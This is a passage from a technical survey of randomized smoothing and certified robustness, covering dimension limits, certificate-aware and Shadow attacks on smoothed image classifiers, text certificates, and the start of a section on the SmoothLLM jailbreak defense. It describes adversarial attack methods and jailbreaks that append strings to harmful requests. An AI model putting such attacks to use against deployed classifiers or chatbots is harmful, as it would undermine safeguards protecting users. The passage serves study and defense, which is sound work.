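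The mismatch is much larger for Lin and colleagues' approximation. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on noise, and reported certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero and 81.1% at 0.5. Direct sampling at the same σ, also without noise training, gave 8.4% and 0.8%. A certificate at radius zero requires only that the right class win more than half of the vote. The approximation gives most of the test set this certificate, but on most of those images the right class does not win a majority of the sampled votes.

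*RRISE* also trains a network to predict the votes, then corrects the predicted radii by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses known cases to decide how far to trust new predictions. This gives a high-probability guarantee, but such guarantees normally hold on average over images like those used for calibration, whereas CERTIFY's error rate applies to each image separately, including one picked by an attacker.

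### Comparison with heuristic defenses

The price of a proof is easiest to see at one radius in one norm. Cohen and colleagues compared their certificates only with an attack on an undefended network, which is a low bar. A closer comparison exists for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Kind of evidence |
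|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser with smoothing, after further training | 91.2% | 65.5% | Proof (lower bound) |
| DiffPure, one draw | 89.0% | 70.0% | Attack (upper bound) |
| DiffPure, average over 50 draws | 93.3% | 77.7% | Attack (upper bound) |

Both defenses clean noisy images with a diffusion model, and their clean accuracies are close. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is 65.5%, which is 12 points below the 77.7% accuracy of the better version of DiffPure under attack and within 5 points of the single-draw version's. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the smoothed classifier could be more robust than DiffPure. DiffPure may not be the strongest heuristic defense in this norm, in which case the gap to the strongest one would be wider.

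A certificate can also be computed without sampling. The 2025 network whose layers limit how fast its output can change needs only one run per image, and its radius has no statistical error. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.4% at a radius of 0.42. Smoothing takes longer because it runs the network on many noisy copies of each image, but it gave a substantially stronger guarantee, with a certified accuracy of 63.8% at the larger radius of 0.5 without outside training data.

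Smoothing lowers clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier is right on 88.6% of images by itself, but with noise and a denoiser placed in front of it, its accuracy fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. At the same noise levels, their CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5%. Protection against changes of up to 0.5 thus lowers accuracy by about 6 points on ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10, while protection beyond a radius of 2 reduces the original accuracy by about a third on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10.

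The certifiable design is not necessarily slower than the heuristic one at prediction time. A vote over 100 copies, with one denoising pass each, takes 100 runs of the diffusion model, while the usual step-by-step process takes several hundred runs for a single image, according to Carlini and colleagues.

The ImageNet attacks on DiffPure described earlier cannot be compared in the same way, because they used an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. On a 224 × 224 color image, that limit allows ℓ2 changes of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the ImageNet tables above.

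## Proven limits on what smoothing can certify

The certified accuracies above are for ℓ2 changes, while most published attacks on image classifiers use an ℓ∞ limit. Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes up to R/√d.

| Image | Pixel values (d) | ℓ2 size of an 8/255 change to every value | ℓ∞ change covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
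|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224 color | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

Image files usually store pixel values in steps of 1/255. On the larger image, a certified radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover changing every value by even one step.

This conversion loses nothing for Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues' proof that the radius is tight also applies to changes that alter every pixel value equally.

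Smoothing can still certify small images at small ℓ∞ limits. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, equivalent to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The best method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0%. The usual limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, at which the CIFAR-10 network with plain noise training and σ = 1.0 certified between 6% and 13% of images. On a 224 × 224 image, certifying that limit would require σ of at least 3.2, over three times the full range of a pixel value, even if all 100,000 draws agreed.

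### Why other noise distributions do not help

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms. For ℓ∞, uniform noise from a cube does much worse than Gaussian noise, even though it is the natural candidate because the permitted changes also form a cube. Suppose the distributions of noisy copies of a 224 × 224 image before and after a change of 8/255 to every value must overlap by half. Gaussian noise achieves this with σ of about 9, but uniform noise has to range from about −3,400 to 3,400.

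Blum and colleagues proved a lower bound on the noise for every distribution. They assume that the same noise distribution is added to every image and that the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. Whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a share τ of the vote, no ℓp change of size r may alter the answer. For p of at least 2, the average squared noise per pixel value must then be at least

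r² · d^(1−2/p) · (1 − τ) / (800τ²)

For ℓ∞, the exponent of d is 1, so the typical noise on a pixel value grows like √d.

The proof shows that the noisy copies of an image must overlap by at least 1 − τ with the noisy copies of any permitted altered version. Otherwise, the guarantee would fail for some base classifier. Under an ℓ∞ limit of r, the longest changes point toward the corners of a cube and have length r√d. Along each of these directions, the noise's typical size must be comparable to r√d, because a change much longer than the noise would leave almost no overlap.

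Many of these directions are perpendicular to one another. With four pixel values, for example, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are all mutually perpendicular. Blum and colleagues show that there are always at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared noise along them adds up to a total proportional to r²d², or r²d for each of the d pixel values. This holds for any choice of noise distribution, because the argument uses only the overlap.

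The bound reliably shows how fast the required noise grows, but it is a weak estimate of how much noise is needed. For a radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image with τ = 0.5, it requires a typical noise of only 0.61, a level at which classifiers can still work. Gaussian noise needs σ of about 18 for the same guarantee. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants.

Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, studied generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z/a|^q) for each pixel value. Setting q = 1 gives Laplace noise, q = 2 gives Gaussian noise, and very large q approaches uniform noise. Hayes matched q to the norm. For ℓ4, his certificate covers a radius r if

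r⁴/a⁴ + 2.03 · √d · r²/a² ≤ −log( 2√(p_A p_B) + 1 − p_A − p_B )

With p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, this gives a radius of 0.12a on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.045a on a 224 × 224 image. The result applies to one certification method, so it does not rule out a better one. Hayes reports that Kumar and colleagues proved in the same year that the certifiable ℓp radius for generalized Gaussian noise shrinks in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2). Images of 224 × 224 pixels have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so at this rate the radius is smaller by a factor of 2.6 for ℓ4 and 7 for ℓ∞.

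The most general result is by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They allow the noise distribution to vary from image to image in any way, so choosing σ separately for each image does not avoid the limit. Their theorem is for two classes and makes two assumptions:

1. If any base classifier gives a class at least ½ + s of the vote at x, it still gives that class at least ½ everywhere within r of x.
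2. For any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least b between them.

If s/b is below a fixed constant, r can be at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). Gaussian noise achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

The second assumption rules out the trivial solution of noise so heavy that every image looks alike. Under ℓ∞, changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 has size 1, and so does changing all of them. Each single-value change must shift the noise distribution noticeably. A geometric property called cotype then implies, roughly, that combining d such changes shifts the distribution about √d times as much. But 1/r steps of size r can produce the same combined change, and the first assumption limits the shift at each step. The radius r therefore has to shrink like 1/√d.

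Yang and colleagues note that the limit also applies to current multi-class certificates, which compare the top class with one rival at a time. They leave open whether a method could do better by using the other classes.

### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius means less on a larger image. They replied that a larger image of the same scene stays recognizable under heavier noise, so a defender can raise σ and certify a larger radius.

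Averaging every 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image and divides the noise level by four. The larger image at σ = 2 is therefore at least as recognizable as the smaller one at σ = 0.5. At the larger σ, the same vote share certifies an ℓ2 radius four times as large. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, which is also four times as large.

This does not contradict the theorems. Blum and colleagues prove that the noise must grow, but their further claim that it will eventually obscure the image depends on what the image contains. Yang and colleagues' second assumption is that two images must remain distinguishable even if they differ in only one pixel value. A classifier that separates dogs from cats can ignore such differences, because pictures of different animals differ in many pixels.

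An experiment by Blum and colleagues also fits the reply. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 48 and 64, and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed similar. They took this as support for their growth rate, but it also shows that noise can grow like √d without ruining the classifier. But enlarging a small image adds no fine detail that noise could destroy, so this was the most favorable case.

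In practice, high-resolution datasets show a much smaller benefit. If resolution were the only difference, a classifier should tolerate seven times as much noise on 224 × 224 ImageNet images as on CIFAR-10 images. With Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser, the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 79% of its original accuracy at σ = 0.5. The ImageNet classifier kept 87% at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1.0, so it tolerated less than twice as much noise for the same relative loss. Part of the shortfall may be because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differ only in small details.

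Yang and colleagues' results for the ℓ1 norm are consistent with this. Their networks, trained with uniform noise and a penalty for unstable predictions, certified 48% of ImageNet images and 47% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0. If the ImageNet networks had tolerated seven times as much noise as the CIFAR-10 networks, they would have certified a much larger radius at the same accuracy.

### Shrinking decision regions

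Smoothing can also reassign part of one class's decision region to another class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* proves that decision regions can shrink under smoothing, which lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and f returns class A inside a ball in the space of CIFAR-10 images and class B everywhere else. The noise moves an image by about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9 on nearly every draw. If the ball has radius 13, almost all noisy copies of its center land outside it, so the smoothed classifier never returns class A. If the ball has radius 15, the smoothed classifier returns class A only within about 5.7 of the center and class B everywhere else.

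Training on noisy images changes the base classifier's regions, but the paper argues that this doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because training and voting have different objectives. In a one-dimensional example of this conflict, half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class A, and the rest belong to class B, split equally between −1 and 1. The noise level is 1, and the base classifier f returns A within some distance of 0.

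| f returns A within | Class A copies classified correctly | Class B copies classified correctly | Average | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 76% | 57.1% | Wrong on all of A |
| 0.9 | 63% | 57% | 60.0% | Right on everything |
| 1.08 | 72% | 49% | 60.3% | Wrong on all of B |

The first row is the natural choice without noise, since it assigns each input to the nearest example. The last row is the best possible classifier of noisy copies, so ideal noise training would find it. It raises the average slightly but pushes class B's share of the vote just below half, so the smoothed classifier gets every class B input wrong. The middle row would be better for smoothing. Because this kind of limit comes from the training objective, a different objective could remove it.

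Other losses may be unavoidable at a given noise level. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proves that some noise levels reduce the set of classifiers that smoothing can produce, which is one reason clean accuracy falls.

### Certificates that use more information

The dimension limits apply to certificates that are computed only from how often f returns each class under one noise distribution. Such a certificate must hold for a flat decision boundary, which is the worst case in the proof of the Gaussian radius, even when the real boundary is curved.

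In the example of the ball of radius 15, nearly all noisy copies of the center land inside the ball. The smoothed classifier's answer at the center is safe against changes of size up to 5.7, but the theorem certifies a radius of only 1.6, even when the vote share is known exactly.

If we measure the vote again with σ = 0.28, the noisy copies land about 15.5 from the center, so class A's share falls below 1%. With a flat boundary 1.6 away, the share would have stayed above 99.99%, so the second measurement rules that boundary out. The ball is essentially the only classifier that fits both exact shares because, by the same Neyman–Pearson argument as before, its exterior captures the most σ = 0.28 noise for a given amount of σ = 0.25 noise. A certificate that used both shares could therefore recover the full 5.7.

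Sampling removes this advantage. The calculation depends on knowing that class A loses only about one vote in ten billion at σ = 0.25. After 100,000 unanimous draws, we can conclude only that it loses fewer than about 7 in 100,000. This bound allows both a flat boundary about 0.95 away and the errors outside the ball, so the second measurement barely improves the certified radius.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) turned the idea of a second noise distribution into a practical certificate. *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) repeated its experiments. SmoothMix, like the consistency method, trains networks for smoothing.

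| Training | Noise level (σ) | Radius | Standard certificate | Double sampling, original | Double sampling, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.4% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.75 | 34.7% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| SmoothMix | 0.25 | 0.75 | 38.4% | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| Noisy images only | 0.5 | 1.25 | 9.1% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Consistency | 0.5 | 1.25 | 23.8% | 28.1% | 27.7% |

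Other researchers reproduced the improvement, but it is only about 3 to 5 points at these radii and often less than 2 at smaller ones.

The extra noise distributions in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* also improve the certificate without lowering clean accuracy, but they take more computation. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that collects much more information about f and is 100 times slower than certificates based on the vote share alone.

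The bound on f's rate of change in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* helps only when it is small. The standard bounds for ordinary deep networks are far too large, so the method suits networks designed so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes.

Another approach reduces the dimension before adding noise, as Blum and colleagues suggested. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects images onto a smaller space that leaves out directions in which natural images vary little. An attacker gains nothing by changing an image in those directions, so the certified region can extend much farther along them. This avoids the limit of Yang and colleagues by giving up their second assumption, since images that differ only in the discarded directions become identical after projection. But an attacker can still change the image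 in a direction the projection keeps, so a larger certified region need not mean a larger ℓ2 radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, but proves an ℓ2 radius for the original image.

None of these methods has replaced the standard certificate. Sun and colleagues' 2025 method, which chooses a noise level for each image, and Lin and colleagues' 2026 fast approximation both still compute the radius from one vote share at one noise level.

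## Attacks on smoothed classifiers, and what a certificate leaves open

A smoothed classifier's certificate gives a lower bound on its robust accuracy. Researchers can also attack the classifier like any other defense, which gives an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds is harder to interpret than either bound.

### Attacks just beyond the certified radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* describes an attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that the classifier got right and certified at a radius R, Cohen and colleagues looked for an adversarial example beyond R. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of these images and within 2R for 53%.

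These successes are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees robustness only within R. They show that many of the certified radii were fairly close to the true ones. For 53% of the images, the true radius is less than 2R, so R is more than half of it. For the other 47%, the attack leaves the true radius unknown.

An attack can fail because the image is more robust than its certificate shows, because the attack is weak, or both. The certificates here were loose for some images. CERTIFY treats all the wrong classes as one class, which can cut the radius to a third of what the full theorem gives. In that case, no attack could succeed within 2R. The network's real decision boundary may also be farther away than the flat, worst-case boundary in the proof.

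The attack was also weak. Its 20 steps of length 0.1 could move an image at most 2.0. The largest radius that Cohen and colleagues could certify in this test was about 0.98, and for an image with that radius the attack had to move in almost a straight line to reach 2R, about 1.96. Each step averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies, far more than most evaluations use. But the attack maximized the average loss, the objective that Salman and colleagues later criticized.

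A hypothetical example with two classes and ten noisy copies of an image shows the problem with that objective. One change to the image leaves nine copies with a 90% probability for the right class and lowers the tenth to one in a million. The average loss is then about 1.5, but the right class still wins the vote by nine to one. Another change lowers all ten copies to 45%. The average loss is only 0.8, but the right class loses every vote. Maximizing the average loss therefore selects the first change, even though only the second makes the classifier wrong.

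An evaluator can find out how much of a gap comes from each cause by keeping the network fixed and improving either the attack or the proof. For smoothed classifiers, Salman and colleagues' attack narrowed the gap by lowering the upper bound, and certificates that use a second noise distribution narrowed it by raising the lower bound.

### An attack that goes far outside the certificate

Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 work, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 to produce a chosen wrong class. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, their best attack succeeded on 40.3% of images, as decided by a vote over 500 noisy copies of each image. At the same noise level, Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and a certificate is supposed to hold against every attack within its radius.

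The two results are compatible because they concern changes of very different sizes. On a 224 × 224 color image, the attack's limit allows ℓ2 changes of up to 12.2, more than six times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at σ = 0.5. If the attack changed every value equally, its limit would have to be about 1.25/255 to stay within that radius.

Subtracting the 40.3% from 100% also doesn't give a robust accuracy. The classifier may have already been wrong about some inputs where the attack succeeded, and some inputs where it failed may still have ended up in a wrong class other than the target.

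An attack would contradict a certificate only if it found a change shorter than the radius computed for that image, and if the new class really led the vote. A narrow majority of 500 noisy copies would not establish that lead. In a two-class vote, a class needs about 58% of 500 votes for its lead to be statistically significant at the usual 0.1% level. Even a confirmed contradiction would not refute the theorem, because each run of CERTIFY has a small chance of overestimating the vote share.

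### When the two numbers do not form a bracket

The consistency check in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* shows how easily a comparison of attacked and certified accuracy can mislead. The classifiers are language models that read a description of network traffic and label it as normal or as a type of intrusion. The paper adds smoothing noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 of these features, and the HIKARI-2021 dataset has 25.

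The two numbers in the published table have different denominators and norms. The difference in norm is large, because changing 14 features by 0.05 each gives an ℓ2 length of 0.19, and changing 25 gives 0.25.

The paper also reports that the smoothed classifier was right on 79% of unattacked samples in the first dataset and 88% in the second. Multiplying the attack results by these shares makes them roughly comparable with the certificates. The paper also gives certified accuracy at the ℓ2 radii that cover the whole attack.

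| Measure | CIC-IDS-2018 (Qwen3 model) | HIKARI-2021 (LLaMA3 model) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, as published | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.05, as published | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, share of all samples | about 72% | about 87% |
| Certified accuracy at a radius that covers the attack | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The gap shrinks from 24 points to about 17 on the first dataset and grows from 17 to about 22 on the second. The two mismatches have opposite effects, so the published gap can be too large or too small.

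At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, the published table lists 100% accuracy under attack on HIKARI-2021 beside a certified accuracy of 70.0%. A certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 to cover that attack. The paper used only 200 noisy copies per certificate, because each copy requires a run of a language model, and at σ = 0.25 this many copies can't certify a radius above 0.46. The corrected lower bound from these certificates is therefore zero.

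The upper bounds are doubtful too. They come from a transfer attack, which took adversarial examples from a different model, one built from decision trees, and did not use the language model's gradients or the smoothing noise. The results are also a clear sign that the attack was weak. Every change allowed at a limit of 0.05 is also allowed at 0.15, so a good attack should succeed at least as often at the larger limit. This attack's success rate was 8.6% at both limits on the first dataset, and fell from 1.6% to zero on the second.

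The paper takes the wide gap as evidence that using 200 copies makes the certificate too cautious. Its own test at radius 0.05 gives this explanation little support, since using 1,000 copies raised certified accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.1% on the first dataset and from 81.7% to 85.8% on the second. The different denominators explain much more of the published gap.

Certified and empirical accuracies in the same table row may come from different networks. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines layers that limit how fast the output can change with random operations inside the network. For CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and an accuracy of 70.1% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Covering this attack would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At the same noise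 level, certified accuracy is 23.4% at radius 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the lower bound for this attack would lie between those figures.

However, the two figures probably come from separately trained networks. Dhar and colleagues describe training on noisy images for the certified experiments and adversarial training for the attack experiments. For chest X-rays, the best clean accuracy is 81.6% in the certified results and 89.5% in the attack results. If the networks differ, a certificate for one provides no lower bound for the other.

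The attack may also have been too weak. Dhar and colleagues held the network's internal random values fixed while they computed each adversarial example, then tested it with new values. They argue that this keeps the gradients well defined. But an example tuned to one set of values may fail on another, as happened in the original tests of random resizing and padding. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks averaging over the internal noise have defeated many earlier defenses of this kind.

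### Certificates for the wrong class

An attacker who is free to make large changes to an image can make a smoothed classifier give a wrong answer and certify it. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking certified defenses*. They called their method the Shadow Attack because many of the changes look like soft shading.

The attack chooses a wrong class c and searches for a change δ that minimizes

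E[ L(f(x + δ + ε), c) ] + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

The first term is small when f assigns most noisy copies of the changed image to c, which also produces a large certified radius. The other terms, weighted by λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, keep the change inconspicuous. C grows with the average change in each color channel, TV with the differences between neighboring pixels, and D with the differences between the red, green and blue changes. The attack does not limit the ℓ2 length of δ, so it can darken or lighten large areas of the picture as long as it does so smoothly.

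Ghiasi and colleagues took 300 steps with 400 noisy copies each. The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. A stricter version, which changed all three color channels equally, succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, a black swan became a hook. The average certified radii were:

| Dataset | Noise level (σ) | Unmodified images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
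| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's text describes the radii of attacked images as larger on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is small. The attack may have done worse on ImageNet because it tried ten wrong classes per image instead of all 999.

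All of these certificates were technically correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues accept. Suppose a clean image has a valid certified radius of 0.47 for the right class and the attacked version has one of 0.65 for a wrong class. The two certified regions can't overlap, because g would have to return both classes in the overlap. The attack must therefore have moved the image a distance of at least 1.12, more than twice the clean image's certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues also made similar attacks on a defense that certifies images without smoothing, so the problem is not limited to randomized methods.

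Certified accuracy also remains valid under the attack, because it covers only changes shorter than the stated radius. But the Shadow Attack shows that a large radius is not a reliable sign that an image is untampered. A rule that rejected CIFAR-10 images with small radii would tend to reject genuine images before attacked ones. On ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, such a rule would catch some attacks, but the radii of genuine and attacked images overlap widely.

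ℓ2 distance is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Raising every value of a 224 × 224 image by 10 out of 255 is barely visible, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 15, about four times the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at σ = 1.0. Small rotations and shifts can also produce large ℓ2 distances. Heuristic defenses have the same limitation; for example, smooth changes defeated DiffPure.

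### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker searching for adversarial examples can also use a certified radius, by skipping the region inside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduces the Certification Aware Attack, which uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than similar attacks, and its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller.

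A certified radius can help an attacker. Suppose the classifier certifies the right answer for an image up to a distance of 0.5. The attacker can skip that region and search outside it. Suppose the search finds a point at a distance of 1.2 with a wrong answer, certified up to 0.3. The attacker can then move almost 0.3 back toward the original image without testing any points on the way, because the wrong answer is guaranteed to hold. This shortens the change to about 0.9. Computing another radius at the new point may allow a further move, and so on until the point is close to the decision boundary.

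Cullen and colleagues repeat the argument in their 2025 position paper and conclude that using certificates may compromise security. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Hiding the radius makes sense for an online service whose users can only send images and read answers. It does little against a white-box attacker, who can run CERTIFY privately with some extra computation. A better search also doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the example, if the certificate is true, no attacker can find a successful change shorter than 0.5. A stronger attack of this kind helps an evaluator because it lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy and narrows the gap to the certified lower bound.

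The claim that certificates compromise security also depends on what the smoothed classifier is compared with. A smoothed classifier that reveals its radii gives an attacker more information than the same classifier without them. That doesn't make it easier to fool than an undefended network, which may have adversarial examples much closer to each image.

### When nobody knows the right label

The position paper's main objection is that a certificate does not show whether an answer is correct or whether someone has altered the input. Cullen and colleagues point out that the radius is a distance within which the predicted class can't change, although researchers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. If the input is already an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different predicted class may be one the model classifies correctly.

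Certified accuracy addresses much of this objection on labeled test data, because it counts only correct answers. A deployed system, however, receives an image without its label or the unaltered original. Suppose the system receives an image x′ and certifies its answer within a radius R. If an attacker changed the original by less than R, the original also lies inside the certified region, so g would have given it the same answer and the attack had no effect. But g may have been wrong about the original too, which the certificate cannot rule out.

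In a second invented example, a user accepts only certified answers. Out of 1,000 unattacked test images, g classifies 800 correctly. At some radius r, the system certifies 600 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 92% of the answers the user accepts are correct.

Now an attacker changes every image by less than r. Ignoring sampling errors, any answer still certified at r must match g's answer on the original image, so wrong certified answers can come only from the 200 images that g already got wrong. The attacker may be able to change all 200 so that their wrong answers have a radius of at least r, and to change some correctly classified images so that their radius falls below r and the user rejects them.

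Moving an image by less than r lowers its certified radius by less than r, so a correct answer is sure to keep its certificate only if it started with a radius of at least 2r. If 400 correct answers meet this condition, the share of accepted answers that are correct could fall to 400 out of 600, or 67%. The accepted answers would then be much less reliable than they were on the clean test, even though the attacker has not broken any certificate.

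An operator can measure all of these quantities on labeled images before deployment. The measurements carry over only if the new inputs resemble the test set and the attacker stays within r, and the operator can't confirm either condition from a certificate. Cullen and colleagues also doubt that results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over to other data. They note that a ball of radius 2 around one sample might contain every other sample in one dataset and none in another. If a certified region includes images that belong to another class, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify those images.

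They argue that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. That is too strong when the user has good reason to believe that attackers can make only small changes, because a large enough radius then means the attack can't have changed the answer. Without such a limit on the attacker, a certificate gives no assurance about the original image. A missing certificate is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify an attack, because PREDICT and CERTIFY also abstain on ordinary images and attackers can force abstentions.

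In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but fear "security theater", in which people see the word "guarantee" and neglect other safeguards. They reject the argument that certificates are tools for specialists, because others who rely on AI systems may misread them. These are claims about how people behave, and Cullen and colleagues call for studies of the question but don't report one. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies to how researchers and vendors describe certificates. Stating the norm, the radius, the test data and the certified accuracy would avoid much of the confusion.

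## Randomized defenses and certificates for language models

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to pixel values, which are numbers. Text is a sequence of words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), and adding 0.1 to a word is meaningless. Defenses for text therefore hide, delete or change some of the words or characters at random. Instead of an ℓ2 radius, most text certificates cover attacks that substitute, insert or delete up to a certain number of words, and some cover added strings up to a certain length.

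### Masking and deleting words

RanMASK, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy of a text and takes a vote over the copies. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search ranking, explains that if an attacker has changed only a few words and each copy hides most of the text, few copies will show all of the changed words. The proof relies on the copies that show none of the changed words, because these are identical to masked copies of the original text.

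Suppose a text has 40 words, each copy shows four of them, and the right class gets 95% of the vote. In the worst case, the attacker wins every copy that shows a changed word:

| Words changed | Copies that hide all of them | Minimum vote for the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| 6 | 50.7% | 45.7% |

The certified radius is therefore five words, regardless of what the attacker replaces them with. The certificate requires masking most of the words in each copy. If each copy showed half of the words, one changed word would appear in half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would certify nothing.

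Some tasks tolerate heavy masking. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG News, a news topic classification task, as 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. At 90%, the median certificate covered five changed words. The medians listed for masking rates of 70% and below are one word higher than the argument above allows, even for a unanimous vote. *MaskPure* approximates one term of its bound, so those medians are better read as estimates.

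Masking keeps every word in its place, so it can't handle an inserted word, which shifts all the words after it. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes words instead and closes the gaps, so that texts of different lengths can produce the same copy. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, a copy loses all of r replaced words with probability 0.9^r, and

vote for the right class after r replacements ≥ p_A − 1 + 0.9^r

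With p_A = 95%, the minimum is 54% for five replacements and 48% for six. Insertions and deletions do less damage than replacements, so the certificate covers any mix of five edits. This bound is simpler than the one for Gaussian noise and may be loose, because the exact worst-case classifier is hard to find under edit distance. The deletion rate also caps the radius. At a 90% deletion rate, even a unanimous vote over unlimited copies can't certify more than six replacements.

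*CERT-ED* (2024) adapted this method to ordinary text and did better than RanMASK on four of five datasets. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete a larger share of longer texts, which can usually spare more words. An attacker who adds or removes words then also changes the deletion rate, so the certificate checks every length that the attacker could reach within the edit limit. On Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts one of five ratings, they measured:

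| Method | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius (words) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.3% | None |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 57.2% | 0.61 |
| *CERT-ED*, 90% deleted | 58.6% | 0.75 |
| *AdaptDel* | 57.0% | 0.99 |

RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions, while the other two also cover insertions and deletions. Smoothing lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points, and the average certificate still covered less than one edit, counting misclassified reviews as zero. Huang and colleagues also report that their method increased the median number of texts inside the certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only four or five more edits, because with 200 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about ten million ways to replace one word.

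A text certificate can also be computed without sampling. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) limit how much one edit can change the output of a convolutional network, so a single run gives the certificate. On AG News, they certified 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two.

### SmoothLLM

These certificates are for classifiers, but a chatbot generates text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, points out that changing one generated token affects all the later ones. Many different answers are also equally acceptable, so a guarantee that the output never changes would be too strict. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it normally refuses, instead uses a yes-or-no test of whether the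 model complied with a harmful request.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defense around that question. It works against attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request:

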